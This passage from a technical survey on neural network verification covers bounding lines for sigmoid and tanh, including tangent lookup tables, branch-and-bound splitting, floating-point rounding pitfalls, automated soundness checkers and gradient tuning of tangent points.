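The lookup divides |l| by the step, drops the fraction and adds 1 to get the index of l′, the next grid point further from 0. The table then returns a tangent that a search found for l′, although the neuron's interval starts at l.

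The tangent is still sound because l′ is to the left of l. The search ensured that the tangent is at or above the curve at l′. By the earlier argument for the critical tangent, a tangent to the concave part that passes this test is nowhere below the curve to the right of l′. It is therefore a sound upper line on [l′, u], which contains [l, u].

Since d* never decreases as l moves left, the stored point is also never to the left of the true one.

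The argument doesn't use the symmetry of sigmoid and tanh. For an S-shaped curve without that symmetry, a program can use the same lookup but needs separate lists for the two lines.

### What the rounding costs

For tanh with l = −1.004, dividing |l| by 0.01 gives 100.4, so the program reads entry 101, which belongs to −1.01. The stored tangent point is 0.46217, while the true d* is 0.45985. At −1.004, the stored tangent is 0.0024 above the curve, while the critical tangent would meet it.

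The critical tangent meets the curve at l′ and rises by its slope times the distance from l′ to l. The curve also rises over that distance, so the excess at l is less than the slope times one step. With a step of 0.01, the excess is below 0.01 for tanh and 0.0025 for sigmoid.

Coarser grids give looser bounds. The area between the two critical tangents on [−1.004, 1] is 0.220, and the last column lists how much the rounded upper line adds to it.

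| Step | Grid point used | Stored tangent point | Height above the curve at −1.004 | Extra area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −1.005 | 0.4602 | 0.0004 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | −1.01 | 0.4622 | 0.0024 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.4963 | 0.039 | 11% |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.6321 | 0.199 | 64% |

On a longer interval, the rounding can even reduce the area. The least-area tangent on [−1.004, 2] touches at the midpoint, 0.498. The first three stored points in the table are closer to 0.498 than d* is, so they give slightly smaller areas than the critical tangent.

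A step of 0.01 is fine enough for most purposes. A finer grid would reduce the area here by less than 1%, and changing the rule for choosing the tangent affects it far more.

### Lookups that break the proof

Rounding to the nearest grid point, or dropping the fraction, maps −1.004 to the entry for −1. The tangent at that entry's point, 0.4583, is 0.0016 below the curve at −1.004, so the upper bound is unsound.

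A program can also draw the wrong line from a correct table entry. CROWN's printed formula takes the slope at the tangent point and makes the line pass through the curve's left end. With the slope stored for −1.01, a line through the curve at −1.004 is parallel to the stored tangent and 0.0024 lower, so it is below the curve at 0.4622, where the stored tangent touches it. The formula is safe only with a point at or to the left of d*. A program that uses it should store a instead of b and round towards 0.

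Interpolating between table entries nearly removes the rounding loss, but it can put the tangent below the curve. For −1.004, the interpolated tangent point is 0.459849, four-tenths of the way from the entry for −1 to the entry for −1.01. The true tangent point is 0.459851, so the interpolated tangent is about two millionths below the curve at the left end.

This error has the same sign for every l checked here. The rate at which d* grows with |l| falls steadily, from 0.465 at |l| = 0.5 to 0.388 at 1, 0.245 at 2 and 0.079 at 6. So d* is concave in |l|, at least numerically, and a straight line between two points on its curve lies below the curve. With a step of 0.1, the interpolated point is up to 0.0002 too far left for |l| between 1 and 1.1.

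The two-constant rule from the binary search fixes this by keeping the higher of two parallel lines. The resulting line is almost as tight as the critical tangent, even with a step of 0.1 and a table a tenth of the size.

Lookups past the end of the table also need care. Programmers often limit an index to the last valid entry so that a read never fails. For l = −600, this would return the point for −500, which is 3.457. The tangent there has a slope of about 0.004, so over the extra 100 units it falls to 0.40 below the curve. This error is much larger than the others, but it appears only on very wide intervals, which tests are unlikely to include.

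### Storing the curve instead

In their paper on Luna, LeCates and Wu describe a different kind of table for CROWN's tangents, one that holds precomputed values of the activation function. In practice, they write, a verifier finds the tangent point d by binary search over these values. This avoids evaluating the function at each step, but the verifier still has to search for every neuron. If the search uses function values only at grid points, it can end only at a grid point, and it has to choose one whose tangent passes the test for a valid bound.

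Kern and colleagues precompute a piecewise-linear approximation of the whole activation function. They extend it to two piecewise-linear functions, one above the curve and one below, and build the linear bounds from these. For any chosen slope, the upper line then only has to lie on or above the upper function at its corners and at l and u, because a line on or above both ends of a straight piece is on or above the whole piece. The drawback is a small gap between the curve and the fitted functions, but the method also works for curves that aren't S-shaped. They illustrate it with Mish, an activation function that first falls and then rises.

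Tables of tangent points could also be used for some other curves. GELU, an activation function common in language models, dips slightly below 0 before it rises. For an interval that contains 0, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* uses a tangent as the lower line and finds two limits for the tangent point by binary search. One limit depends only on l and the other only on u, so two short tables could replace these searches.

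### GenBaB's table of branching points

That paper uses a lookup table for a different decision. It introduces GenBaB, a branch-and-bound method that is part of α,β-CROWN. When the first bound is too loose to prove a property, GenBaB picks a neuron and splits its interval [l, u] at a branching point p. It then tries to prove the property separately for [l, p] and [p, u]. Shorter intervals allow tighter lines, and if the proof still fails for one part, GenBaB can split again.

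For ReLU the natural branching point is 0, because the function is linear on both sides of it. A curved function has no such obvious choice. GenBaB measures a branching point by the total area between the upper and lower lines after the split:

P(p) = (area between the lines on [l, p]) + (area between the lines on [p, u])

The best p depends on both ends, so the table needs two indices. For tanh on [−1, 2] with least-area lines, the areas are:

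| Branching point | Area on the left part | Area on the right part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no split | – | – | 1.11 |
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.559 | 0.640 |
| 0.5 (midpoint) | 0.143 | 0.203 | 0.346 |
| 0.87 (best) | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.248 |

The point 0, where tanh changes from convex to concave, is a poor place to split this interval. Tanh is almost straight near 0, so two lines fit it well there. Most of the looseness comes from the bend further right, which a split at 0 does not divide.

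After a split at 0.87, the left part still starts at −1, so its upper line comes from the same entry as before, and only its lower line needs a new lookup. The right part lies entirely above 0, so it needs no lookup.

GenBaB fills its table by trying candidate points 0.01 apart for intervals within [−5, 5]. The table takes 4 megabytes, which matches a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 end points with four bytes per pair. Building it took 49 seconds for a sigmoid model and 55 seconds for a tanh model. Both times are less than a fifth of GenBaB's 300-second limit per image in the experiments.

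A table for a function of two inputs, such as multiplication, needs four indices and takes up 800 megabytes even with a step of 0.1. The paper suggests that a small neural network could replace such large tables, and notes that clipping the network's prediction to the interval would guarantee a valid branching point.

Clipping is enough here because soundness doesn't depend on where the split is. Any p between l and u gives two parts that cover the whole interval, and the verifier draws new sound lines on each. GenBaB can therefore look up the nearest pair of end points, whether that rounds them up or down. If the table returns no valid point, GenBaB splits at the midpoint. But in a table of tangent points, clipping a guess to [0, u] would not make the tangent there a sound bound.

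### Results on sigmoid and tanh networks

The paper tests GenBaB on networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 1/255. It leaves out images that plain CROWN already verifies and images for which an attack finds a counterexample. The table shows how many of 100 remaining images each version verified. A label such as 4×100 means four layers of 100 neurons.

| Network | No splitting | Splitting at midpoints | Better choice of neuron | Better choice of neuron and table |
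|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Over the six networks, GenBaB raised the total number of proofs from 157 to 255 out of a possible 600. Most of the gain came from choosing better neurons to split, and the table of branching points added only four proofs. To choose a neuron, GenBaB estimates how much splitting each candidate would tighten the final bound, reusing linear bounds it saved during the first pass.

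The table helped more with other functions, adding 17 proofs out of 300 on GELU networks and six out of 300 on networks that use sine. For sigmoid and tanh, splitting at the midpoint is nearly as good in practice, even though the best split point on [−1, 2] gives an area more than a quarter smaller. The area for one neuron is evidently a poor predictor of how many properties a verifier can prove. GenBaB can also make up for a poor split by splitting again.

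Splitting still helps when the changes to the image are larger. At 8/255 per pixel, GenBaB verified 37 images instead of 16 on a sigmoid network and 19 instead of 11 on a tanh network. The paper doesn't report the table's separate contribution to these results.

Splitting added less on eight older MNIST networks. GenBaB proved more of the first 100 test images on six of them, with the largest gains on two sigmoid networks (from 62 to 71 and from 84 to 92) and two tanh networks (from 72 to 78 and from 69 to 75). Splitting added nothing on the other two. The paper attributes this to initial bounds that were too loose on the unproved images, possibly because these networks were not trained to be robust.

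The MNIST comparison also includes a published result for another verifier, Marabou, which lists proofs for 96 of 100 images on one sigmoid network. An attack showed that at most 92 could be proved, so at least four of the proofs must be wrong. An attack is much less likely to expose a lookup error of a few millionths, because the error matters only when the final bound is almost exactly zero.

The same experiments compare plain CROWN with DeepPoly. CROWN verified more images on all four sigmoid networks, for example 53 against 30 on the one with six layers of 100 neurons. Among the tanh networks, CROWN verified more on two, by 44 to 18 and 55 to 16, but DeepPoly verified more on the two with six layers, by 38 to 18 and 39 to 24. Long mixed intervals could explain DeepPoly's lead there, since CROWN's critical tangents enclose more area than DeepPoly's lines when one end is far from 0. But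 the paper doesn't report the intervals, and its DeepPoly figures come from an earlier study, so differences between the two programs may also contribute.

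## Rounding errors, saturation and very short intervals

The soundness proofs for chords and tangents assume exact real numbers, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number, the usual format for neural networks, has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) apart, so even the closest 32-bit value to tanh can be off by up to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. This error can put a line on the wrong side of the curve. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, which makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller but doesn't remove them.

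### Short intervals

The slope of a chord is (s(u) − s(l)) / (u − l). On a short interval both differences are tiny, and a small error in s(u) or s(l) becomes a large error in the slope. Take tanh on [1, 1 + 2⁻²⁰], which is about a millionth wide, and suppose the program always gets the 32-bit number nearest to the true value of tanh:

| | Exact | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| tanh(l) | 0.761594156 | 0.761594176 |
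| tanh(u) | 0.761594556 | 0.761594534 |
| Difference | 4.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.58 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Slope of the chord | 0.420 | 0.375 |

Subtracting two nearby floating-point numbers adds no new error, so the whole 11% comes from rounding the two values of tanh.

The wrong slope does little harm here because the interval is too short for the line to move far from the curve. The problem is that the chord, which should be the lower line on this interval, starts 2 × 10⁻⁸ above the curve because rounding raised the computed value of tanh(1).

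On a wide interval, rounding can put a chord on the wrong side of the curve only near its ends, because the curve bends away from the chord in between. Near x = 1, the largest gap between tanh and its chord is about 0.08 times the square of the interval's width. At a width of 0.0006, this gap is 3 × 10⁻⁸, no bigger than the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, and on shorter intervals the entire chord can be on the wrong side. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same can happen at widths below about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

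Rounding can also cause a wrong choice between chord and tangent. On [−0.0001, 0.0001] tanh is so nearly straight that 32-bit arithmetic gives a slope of exactly 1 for the chord and for the tangents at both ends. Both slope tests then pass, which is impossible in exact arithmetic, and the program uses y = x as both the upper and the lower line. This line is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ above the curve at the right end and the same distance below it at the left.

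If l and u are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, so DeepZ and DeepPoly return a constant in that case.

### Saturation

Tanh is always less than 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic tanh(x) rounds to exactly 1 beyond x = 9.01, where the true value is closer to 1 than to the largest 32-bit number below 1. In 64-bit arithmetic this happens beyond 19.06. Sigmoid rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic beyond 17.33. It doesn't have this problem on the left, where its values approach 0, because floating-point numbers are much denser there.

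On [9.5, 10] a program therefore computes a chord with slope 0 and height 1. This chord is unsound as a lower line because it lies above the curve on the whole interval, by 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ at 9.5. Using the next 32-bit number below 1 as the height would lower the line by 6 × 10⁻⁸ and make it sound.

The slope formula 1 − tanh²(x) loses accuracy well before that. At x = 8 the 32-bit result is 6% too large, because the gap between tanh(8) and 1 is only about four times the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. The equivalent formula 4e⁻²ˣ / (1 + e⁻²ˣ)² avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers and keeps almost full accuracy.

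An error in a line's slope has a larger effect further from the touching point. For l = −500, the critical tangent touches tanh at 3.457, and an error of 9 × 10⁻⁸ in its slope shifts the line at the left end by about 0.00005. A table of tangent points that covers such wide intervals should therefore be computed in 64-bit arithmetic, even if the verifier itself uses 32 bits.

### Slopes close to zero

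Zhang and colleagues write CROWN's lines as α(y + β), where α is the slope and y the pre-activation. To get β, a program must divide by α, which is nearly zero when the line touches a flat part of the curve. For the tangent to tanh at 8, the 32-bit value of β is about 2.1 million. 32-bit numbers of that size are 1/8 apart, so adding β to y effectively rounds y to the nearest eighth.

At 9.5 the computed slope is exactly 0. The division gives infinity, and multiplying infinity by 0 gives NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result. Testing whether NaN is greater or less than a number always returns false, so a program that declares a property proved unless the limit is above zero would accept the property without proof.

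Zhang and colleagues advise computing the intercept αβ directly when α is close to 0. In the form ax + b, the same tangent is the constant 1.

### Errors in the library's own tanh

The examples so far assume that the computer's tanh returns the floating-point number nearest the true value. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, requires this for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, but only recommends it for functions such as tanh and the exponential. Mathematical libraries commonly allow an error of a few units in the last digit, and the result can differ between a processor and a graphics card. Setting the processor to round upwards does not guarantee that tanh returns a number above the true value, so a program that needs guaranteed bounds has to widen each value by the library's documented error.

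Computing tanh directly from its definition is worse. In 32-bit arithmetic, eˣ overflows to infinity when x exceeds about 88.7, and the formula then divides infinity by infinity.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a theory of how far rounding can move a network's output, but leaves out sigmoid and tanh because their implementations round. Murray expects including them to add one more term to the error bound.

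### Rounding outward

DeepZ and DeepPoly handle rounding errors by storing each coefficient as an interval. They round the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact coefficient.

Rounding a single slope coefficient up or down would not make the bound safe over the whole interval, because lowering the slope lowers the line where z is positive but raises it where z is negative. Singh and colleagues also add error terms in DeepZ because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions.

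Back-substitution chooses between a neuron's two lines by the sign of the neuron's coefficient. If the coefficient is an interval that contains 0, its sign is unknown, so DeepPoly uses neither line and replaces the whole term with a constant computed from the neuron's fixed limits.

Singh and colleagues found that an upper chord drawn from the left end of the curve can cross the curve before it reaches the right end, and that this happens frequently for small perturbations. On [−1 − 2⁻²⁰, −1], the mirror image of the earlier example, the computed chord starts 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ above the curve, crosses it about halfway along and ends 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ below it. As a further safeguard for sigmoid and tanh, DeepPoly replaces the sloping lines with constant bounds when it detects a crossing. The lower bound is s(l) rounded down, and the upper bound is s(u) rounded up.

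On this interval the range is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ high. A thousand such neurons with weights of 1 would add less than 0.0005 to the final limit, so the fallback usually loosens it only slightly. Like interval arithmetic, the fallback discards the neuron's dependence on the inputs, but that dependence is small when the perturbations are this small.

A less drastic repair is to accept the computed slope k as it is and correct only the constant. For a lower chord, the program takes

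b = min(s(l) − k · l, s(u) − k · u)

and rounds every step so that b can only come out too low. The line kx + b is then at or below the curve at both ends. It is therefore at or below the exact chord, and sound wherever the exact chord is. On [1, 1 + 2⁻²⁰], with the faulty slope of 0.375, the line is only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ below the curve at the right end, apart from what the rounding of b adds. For a tangent, the two-constant rule from the binary search does the same job.

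Repairing the lines does not make the whole proof sound, because the verifier also rounds when it combines them. For a sum of n products, the standard worst-case bound on the rounding error is about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, this is about 0.00006 times that sum, which can be far larger than the errors in computing tanh.

### What auto_LiRPA guarantees

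Two recent papers disagree about whether CROWN and its successors control these errors. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) count CROWN among the methods that handle floating-point arithmetic and correctly bound the exact network. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, which is built on auto_LiRPA, among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

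Murray's description fits the software better, because auto_LiRPA computes its bounds with ordinary PyTorch operations, which round to the nearest floating-point number and have no setting for rounding up or down. Singh and colleagues also noted in 2019 that Fast-Lin, CROWN's predecessor, was unsound in floating-point arithmetic and that fixing it would not be trivial.

auto_LiRPA's bounds are thus sound as mathematics, but the numbers it returns are approximations with no proven limit on their error. Running it in 64-bit arithmetic makes the errors much smaller. Some users may also want to accept a proof only if the final limit is clearly below zero, though such a margin is rigorous only if it exceeds a proven bound on the rounding.

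In practice, looseness from other sources usually keeps rounding errors from causing a false certification. In the two-neuron example, the computed limit was 0.35 above the true maximum, so rounding would have to lower the limit by more than 0.35 before the verifier certified a network that was not robust.

### When certificates fail

Murray tested whether looseness of this kind is enough to protect a certificate. The experiments use ReLU networks and Lipschitz certificates rather than linear bounds on individual neurons. A Lipschitz certifier computes a number L that limits how fast the predicted class's lead over a rival can shrink as the input changes. It certifies an image if the lead is greater than L times the allowed distance. The certifier that Murray attacked uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

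Murray found false certificates for each of three 32-bit image classifiers, collecting 30 pairs of inputs per classifier that the network classified differently although the certifier had ruled this out. But the allowed distances were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. At the distances normally used for these networks, a search starting from certified test images found no failures.

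An attacker who controls the weights can use rounding errors to produce false certificates. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the large numbers erases the small differences between scores. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to two other networks produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

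The same trick would not work directly on a tanh layer, because adding a million to the pre-activation would saturate the neuron and erase its signal. An attacker could instead give an always-saturated neuron an output weight of a million and cancel the resulting term with the bias. The final sum would lose the same digits, and a verifier that uses chord and tangent bounds in exact arithmetic would not detect this.

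Outward rounding guards against this, but it can require a lot of computation. Murray ran GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards, on five ReLU networks. The table shows the percentage of test images that were both classified correctly and proved robust.

| Network | 64-bit analysis | 32-bit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
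| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54 | 0.00 |

The safeguards did not prevent any proofs in 64-bit arithmetic, but they made the tool nearly useless on four of the five networks in 32-bit arithmetic. This happened because the tool adds an allowance for rounding error to every product, and these allowances compound through the layers.

Even with outward rounding, a verifier's bounds can miss the deployed network's output if the network adds numbers in a different order. Szász and colleagues give the example of summing 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding the two large numbers first gives the exact answer, 1, but adding 1 to 2⁵³ first gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. A verifier that uses the first order would report that the sum is exactly 1, while the deployed network might compute 0.

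They exploited this by building networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the calculation, and every verifier they tested missed the change. Murray considers DeepZ and DeepPoly sound for floating-point networks. Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound when the order of calculation can vary from run to run, as it often does on parallel hardware. Murray's searches suggest that the danger is small for a network that nobody has tampered with, but a certificate for a network from an untrusted source needs to take into account how the network will run.

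### Checking the rules automatically

An implementation can be unsound for reasons other than rounding. Several formulas quoted in earlier sections contain misprints that produce much larger errors, and researchers have built tools to catch such mistakes.

*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small programming language for bounding rules. A user writes down what the bounds must satisfy and how to compute them for one neuron. The system turns this into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, an automatic solver, which either proves the rule for all possible intervals or finds a counterexample. DeepPoly's rules for ReLU and weighted sums take 13 lines. The researchers tested the checker by planting random bugs, such as a minus in place of a plus or an upper limit in place of a lower one, and it detected unsoundness in every operation they tried.

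ConstraintFlow's checker does not support sigmoid or tanh, and neither does its successor, ProveSound (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*). Users can write rules for the two functions, but the solver works with polynomials, and questions that involve exponentials may be undecidable. ProveSound can verify rules for HardTanh and HardSigmoid, which are piecewise-linear approximations of the two functions. For DeepPoly, this takes about three seconds or less.

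The 2025 paper suggests extending ProveSound with δ-complete solvers, which answer such questions up to a small tolerance. dReal, which Vertovec and colleagues used for comparison, is one of these solvers. Exact chords and tangents touch the curve, and a δ-complete solver can't distinguish touching from crossing, however small the tolerance. It could approve a rule only if the rule left a small gap between the line and the curve everywhere.

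Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, had language models write new bounding rules and used ConstraintFlow's checker to reject unsound ones. After each failed attempt, the models received counterexamples and a score for how badly it had failed, then tried again. The checker could not handle sigmoid, so the researchers verified those rules and supplied counterexamples by hand.

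These checkers also assume real arithmetic, so they would catch a wrong formula for ReLU but not a rounding error in the program that applies it. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a compiler that turns ConstraintFlow's single-neuron rules into code for whole layers. This avoids the mistakes that can occur when someone rewrites a checked rule by hand, but the compiled code still has to round.

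*TorchLean* (2026) checks CROWN certificates in the proof assistant Lean and accounts for rounding with an explicit model of 32-bit arithmetic. It lists separately the properties of the real hardware that it assumes. A proof assistant can also accept a human argument about convexity where an automatic solver fails on the exponential, so in principle this approach suits sigmoid and tanh better than automatic solvers do. TorchLean does not yet include the full α,β-CROWN procedure, as the search for good lines and the splitting of intervals are still being rebuilt in Lean.

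## Tuning the tangent point for the property being proved

Minimum-slope, critical and least-area lines depend only on the neuron's interval. But any tangent in the valid range is sound, and which one gives the tightest final bound depends on the property and the rest of the network. A verifier can therefore adjust the tangent points to tighten that bound.

### The valid ranges

The table uses tanh as the example and gives the range of tangent points for each case, along with the slopes that range allows. Where the chord is sound, it is the best line on that side, so there is nothing to tune.

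| Interval | Upper line touches in | Slope | Lower line touches in | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | [1, 2] | 0.071 to 0.420 | chord | 0.202 |
| [−2, −1] | chord | 0.202 | [−2, −1] | 0.071 to 0.420 |
| [−1, 2] | [0.458, 2] | 0.071 to 0.816 | [−1, −0.770] | 0.420 to 0.582 |
| [−1, 6] | [0.458, 6] | 0.00002 to 0.816 | chord | 0.252 |
| [−1, 0.3] | chord | 0.810 | [−1, −0.149] | 0.420 to 0.978 |

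On a mixed interval, the upper line is sound only if it touches the curve at d* or to its right, so a program that knows d* only approximately must use a slight overestimate. A line that touches beyond u is still sound, but it lies above the tangent at u over the whole interval.

The tuning algorithm printed in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gets one of these ranges wrong. Whenever one line is the chord, the algorithm lets the other touch the curve anywhere in [l, u]. This is correct for one-sided intervals, but on [−1, 0.3] it would allow a lower tangent at 0, even though that line is 0.009 above the curve at 0.3.

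### Following the gradient

After back-substitution, the limit on the violation v is a formula in the touching points, so a program can compute how the limit changes as each point moves. When the touching point d of a tangent moves, the tangent's height at z changes at the rate

s″(d) · (z − d)

The z that counts is the pre-activation at the corner of the input box where the linear bound is largest.

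In the two-neuron network used earlier, v = tanh(z₁) − tanh(z₂) − 1.7, and both neurons have the interval [−1, 2]. The upper bound on v uses the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second. With CROWN's critical tangents, which touch at 0.458 and −0.770, this bound is largest at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 0.75, where z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0.5. Moving the upper tangent point to the right lowers the upper line at z₁ = 2 by about 1.08 per unit moved, initially. Moving the lower tangent point to the right would also lower the bound, but that point is already at the right end of its range.

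The table shows three steps of gradient descent, each of 0.2 times the gradient:

| Step | Upper touching point | Lower touching point | Limit on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.458 | −0.770 | −0.105 |
| 1 | 0.674 | −0.770 | −0.336 |
| 2 | 0.878 | −0.770 | −0.404 |
| 3 | 0.825 | −0.805 | −0.423 |

In step 1 the gradient would have moved the lower touching point to −0.579, where the tangent is 0.39 above the curve at the right end. The program moves it back to −0.770, the nearest valid point, a correction called clipping. After step 2 the upper line is flatter than the lower one, which moves the worst corner to x₁ = −0.75 and reverses the direction in which the upper touching point moves.

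The best tangent points are 0.770 and −0.770, which give the parallel lines of slope 0.582 from the earlier comparison and their limit of −0.429.

Every row of the table is a valid bound, so the program can stop after any step. If the predicted class has a head start of 1.5 instead of 1.7, CROWN's lines give a limit of +0.095 and the least-area lines give +0.050, so neither proves the network robust. After one gradient step the limit is −0.136, which does prove it robust.

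### Area as a guide

The best lines in this example enclose slightly more area than the least-area lines, but the difference can be much larger. Zhang, Wu and colleagues work through a network with two sigmoid neurons, each on the interval [−2, 2]. With least-area lines, the verifier bounds the winning margin between −0.079 and 6.073, which does not prove that the margin is always positive. The tangents at the two ends of the interval enclose six times as much area, but they bound the margin between 0.177 and 5.817, which proves the property. Tuned lines narrow the range further, to between 0.307 and 5.693. On 20 larger sigmoid networks, Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that VeriNet, which uses least-area lines, proved the largest average radius on 13, and DeepCert, which often uses parallel lines, did so on the other seven.

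The best tangents are known in advance when a network has no negative weights. All pre-activations then reach their upper limits at the same input, so a final upper bound depends only on the height of each upper line at u. The tangent at u has the smallest possible height there. Zhang, Wu and colleagues use this in a verifier called NeWise, which takes the end tangent where it is sound and the chord otherwise. It proved larger average radii than three other tools on all 22 sigmoid networks they trained without negative weights, by up to 96%. The 251% improvement in the paper's abstract is in the standard deviation of the radii, not their average.

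Among ordinary networks, the same rule beat the other tools on all 11 convolutional ones, but on nine fully connected ones its radii were about 10% smaller than those of DeepCert and VeriNet. No fixed choice of tangent suits every network, which is the main argument for tuning.

### α-CROWN on S-shaped functions

auto_LiRPA tunes its lines with a method called α-CROWN. Xu, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for ReLU, where α is the slope of a lower line through the origin and any α from 0 to 1 is sound. For sigmoid and tanh, the adjustable numbers are the touching points. The library's project page, Verified-Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA* (2020), dates this extension to July 2021.

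Each iteration has four steps:

1. Clip every touching point to its valid range and draw the tangents.
2. Run back-substitution to get the bound on the output.
3. Compute the gradient of that bound with respect to the touching points.
4. Move the points in the direction that tightens the bound.

The library appears to clip the points when it draws the lines, as listed here, rather than right after it moves them. This order is safer because the valid range depends on the neuron's interval, which may change between the two steps.

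The auto_LiRPA documentation page *Bound Options* lists the default settings. One ordinary CROWN pass supplies the starting lines, and the optimiser is Adam, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a decay factor of 0.98. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so its first step moves each parameter by about the learning rate. In the two-neuron network, that would move the upper touching point from 0.458 to about 0.958. This overshoots the best point, 0.770, but still improves the limit from −0.105 to −0.381.

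Steps can overshoot, so the bound sometimes gets worse from one iteration to the next. The library therefore keeps the best result instead of the last, which is sound because every iteration gives a valid bound. By default, it starts saving results only halfway through the run.

By default, auto_LiRPA tunes only the bound on the network's output, not the intervals of the hidden neurons. It can also tune those intervals, each with its own set of parameters, because the best tangent for one neuron's upper limit may be poor for another's. An option lets all neurons in a layer share one set of parameters, which saves memory but loosens the bounds slightly.

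The clearest measurement of what tuning adds comes from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. It compares plain CROWN with tuned bounds, before any splitting of intervals, on the first 100 MNIST test images:

| Network | Plain CROWN | Tuned bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 53 | 62 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 63 | 81 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 49 | 62 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 65 | 84 |
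| Tanh 6×100 | 18 | 65 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 24 | 72 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 44 | 58 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 55 | 69 |

Tuning raises the total from 371 proofs to 553. Splitting intervals afterwards adds only 32 more.

The largest gains are on the two six-layer tanh networks, where plain CROWN had trailed DeepPoly. On long intervals the optimiser can replace the steep critical tangent with a flatter one, and the tuned bounds verify many more images on these networks than DeepPoly does.

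### Tuning the slope instead

In *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024) tune the slope of each tangent and compute its intercept from that slope, a method they call α-sig.

A tangent to sigmoid with slope α touches the curve where σ(1 − σ) = α, with σ short for sigmoid(d). This is a quadratic equation in σ, and for α between 0 and 1/4 its solutions are

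σ = (1 ± √(1 − 4α)) / 2

The plus sign gives the touching point to the right of 0, for an upper line, and the minus sign gives the one to the left, for a lower line. Inverting sigmoid then gives the touching point and the intercept:

d = ln(σ / (1 − σ))

b = σ − αd

For α = 0.204, the upper line touches the sigmoid at d = 0.917, where σ = 0.714, and has intercept b = 0.527. Chevalier and colleagues write the touching point as d = ±arccosh(1/(2α) − 1), and the positive solution is the same 0.917.

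For tanh, the slope is 1 − tanh²(d), so

tanh(d) = ±√(1 − α)

and the intercept is again tanh(d) − αd.

The intercept b = s(d) − αd has derivative −d with respect to the slope α. Differentiating gives s′(d) · d′ − αd′ − d, where d′ is the rate at which the tangent point d moves as α changes, and the first two terms cancel because s′(d) = α. The height of the line at z therefore changes at the rate z − d, as if the line were pivoting about its tangent point. A program can use this rate to update the slope directly.

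### Slope limits

α-sig keeps each slope within its valid range, which for an upper line runs from s′(u) to s′(d*), and computes both limits before the optimisation starts.

To find d*, Chevalier and colleagues approximate the curve near a guess with a parabola, find the parabola's tangent that passes through the end of the interval, and repeat from the new point. They report that this converges faster than Newton's method with similar computation per step. However, the method can approach d* from the unsafe side. For tanh with l = −2 and a first guess of 1, the first step gives 0.747, to the left of d* = 0.770, and the tangent there is 0.048 below the curve at the left end. The next step is still about 0.0001 too far left, so a program should test the final slope or move it slightly to the safe side.

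When the chord is the best line, the two limits coincide at the chord's slope. The printed test for this case contains a misprint. For an upper line on sigmoid, it should be

σ(u) − σ′(u) · (u − l) ≤ σ(l)

but the paper has u and l in place of σ(u) and σ(l). That version can never hold, because it would require the curve to have a slope of at least 1.

The chord also needs its own intercept, because the formula for b always gives a tangent. A tangent with the chord's slope is still a sound bound, but it is looser than the chord. For tanh on [−1, 0.3] the difference is only 0.009, but on [1, 2] the lower tangent with that slope is 1.16 below the chord.

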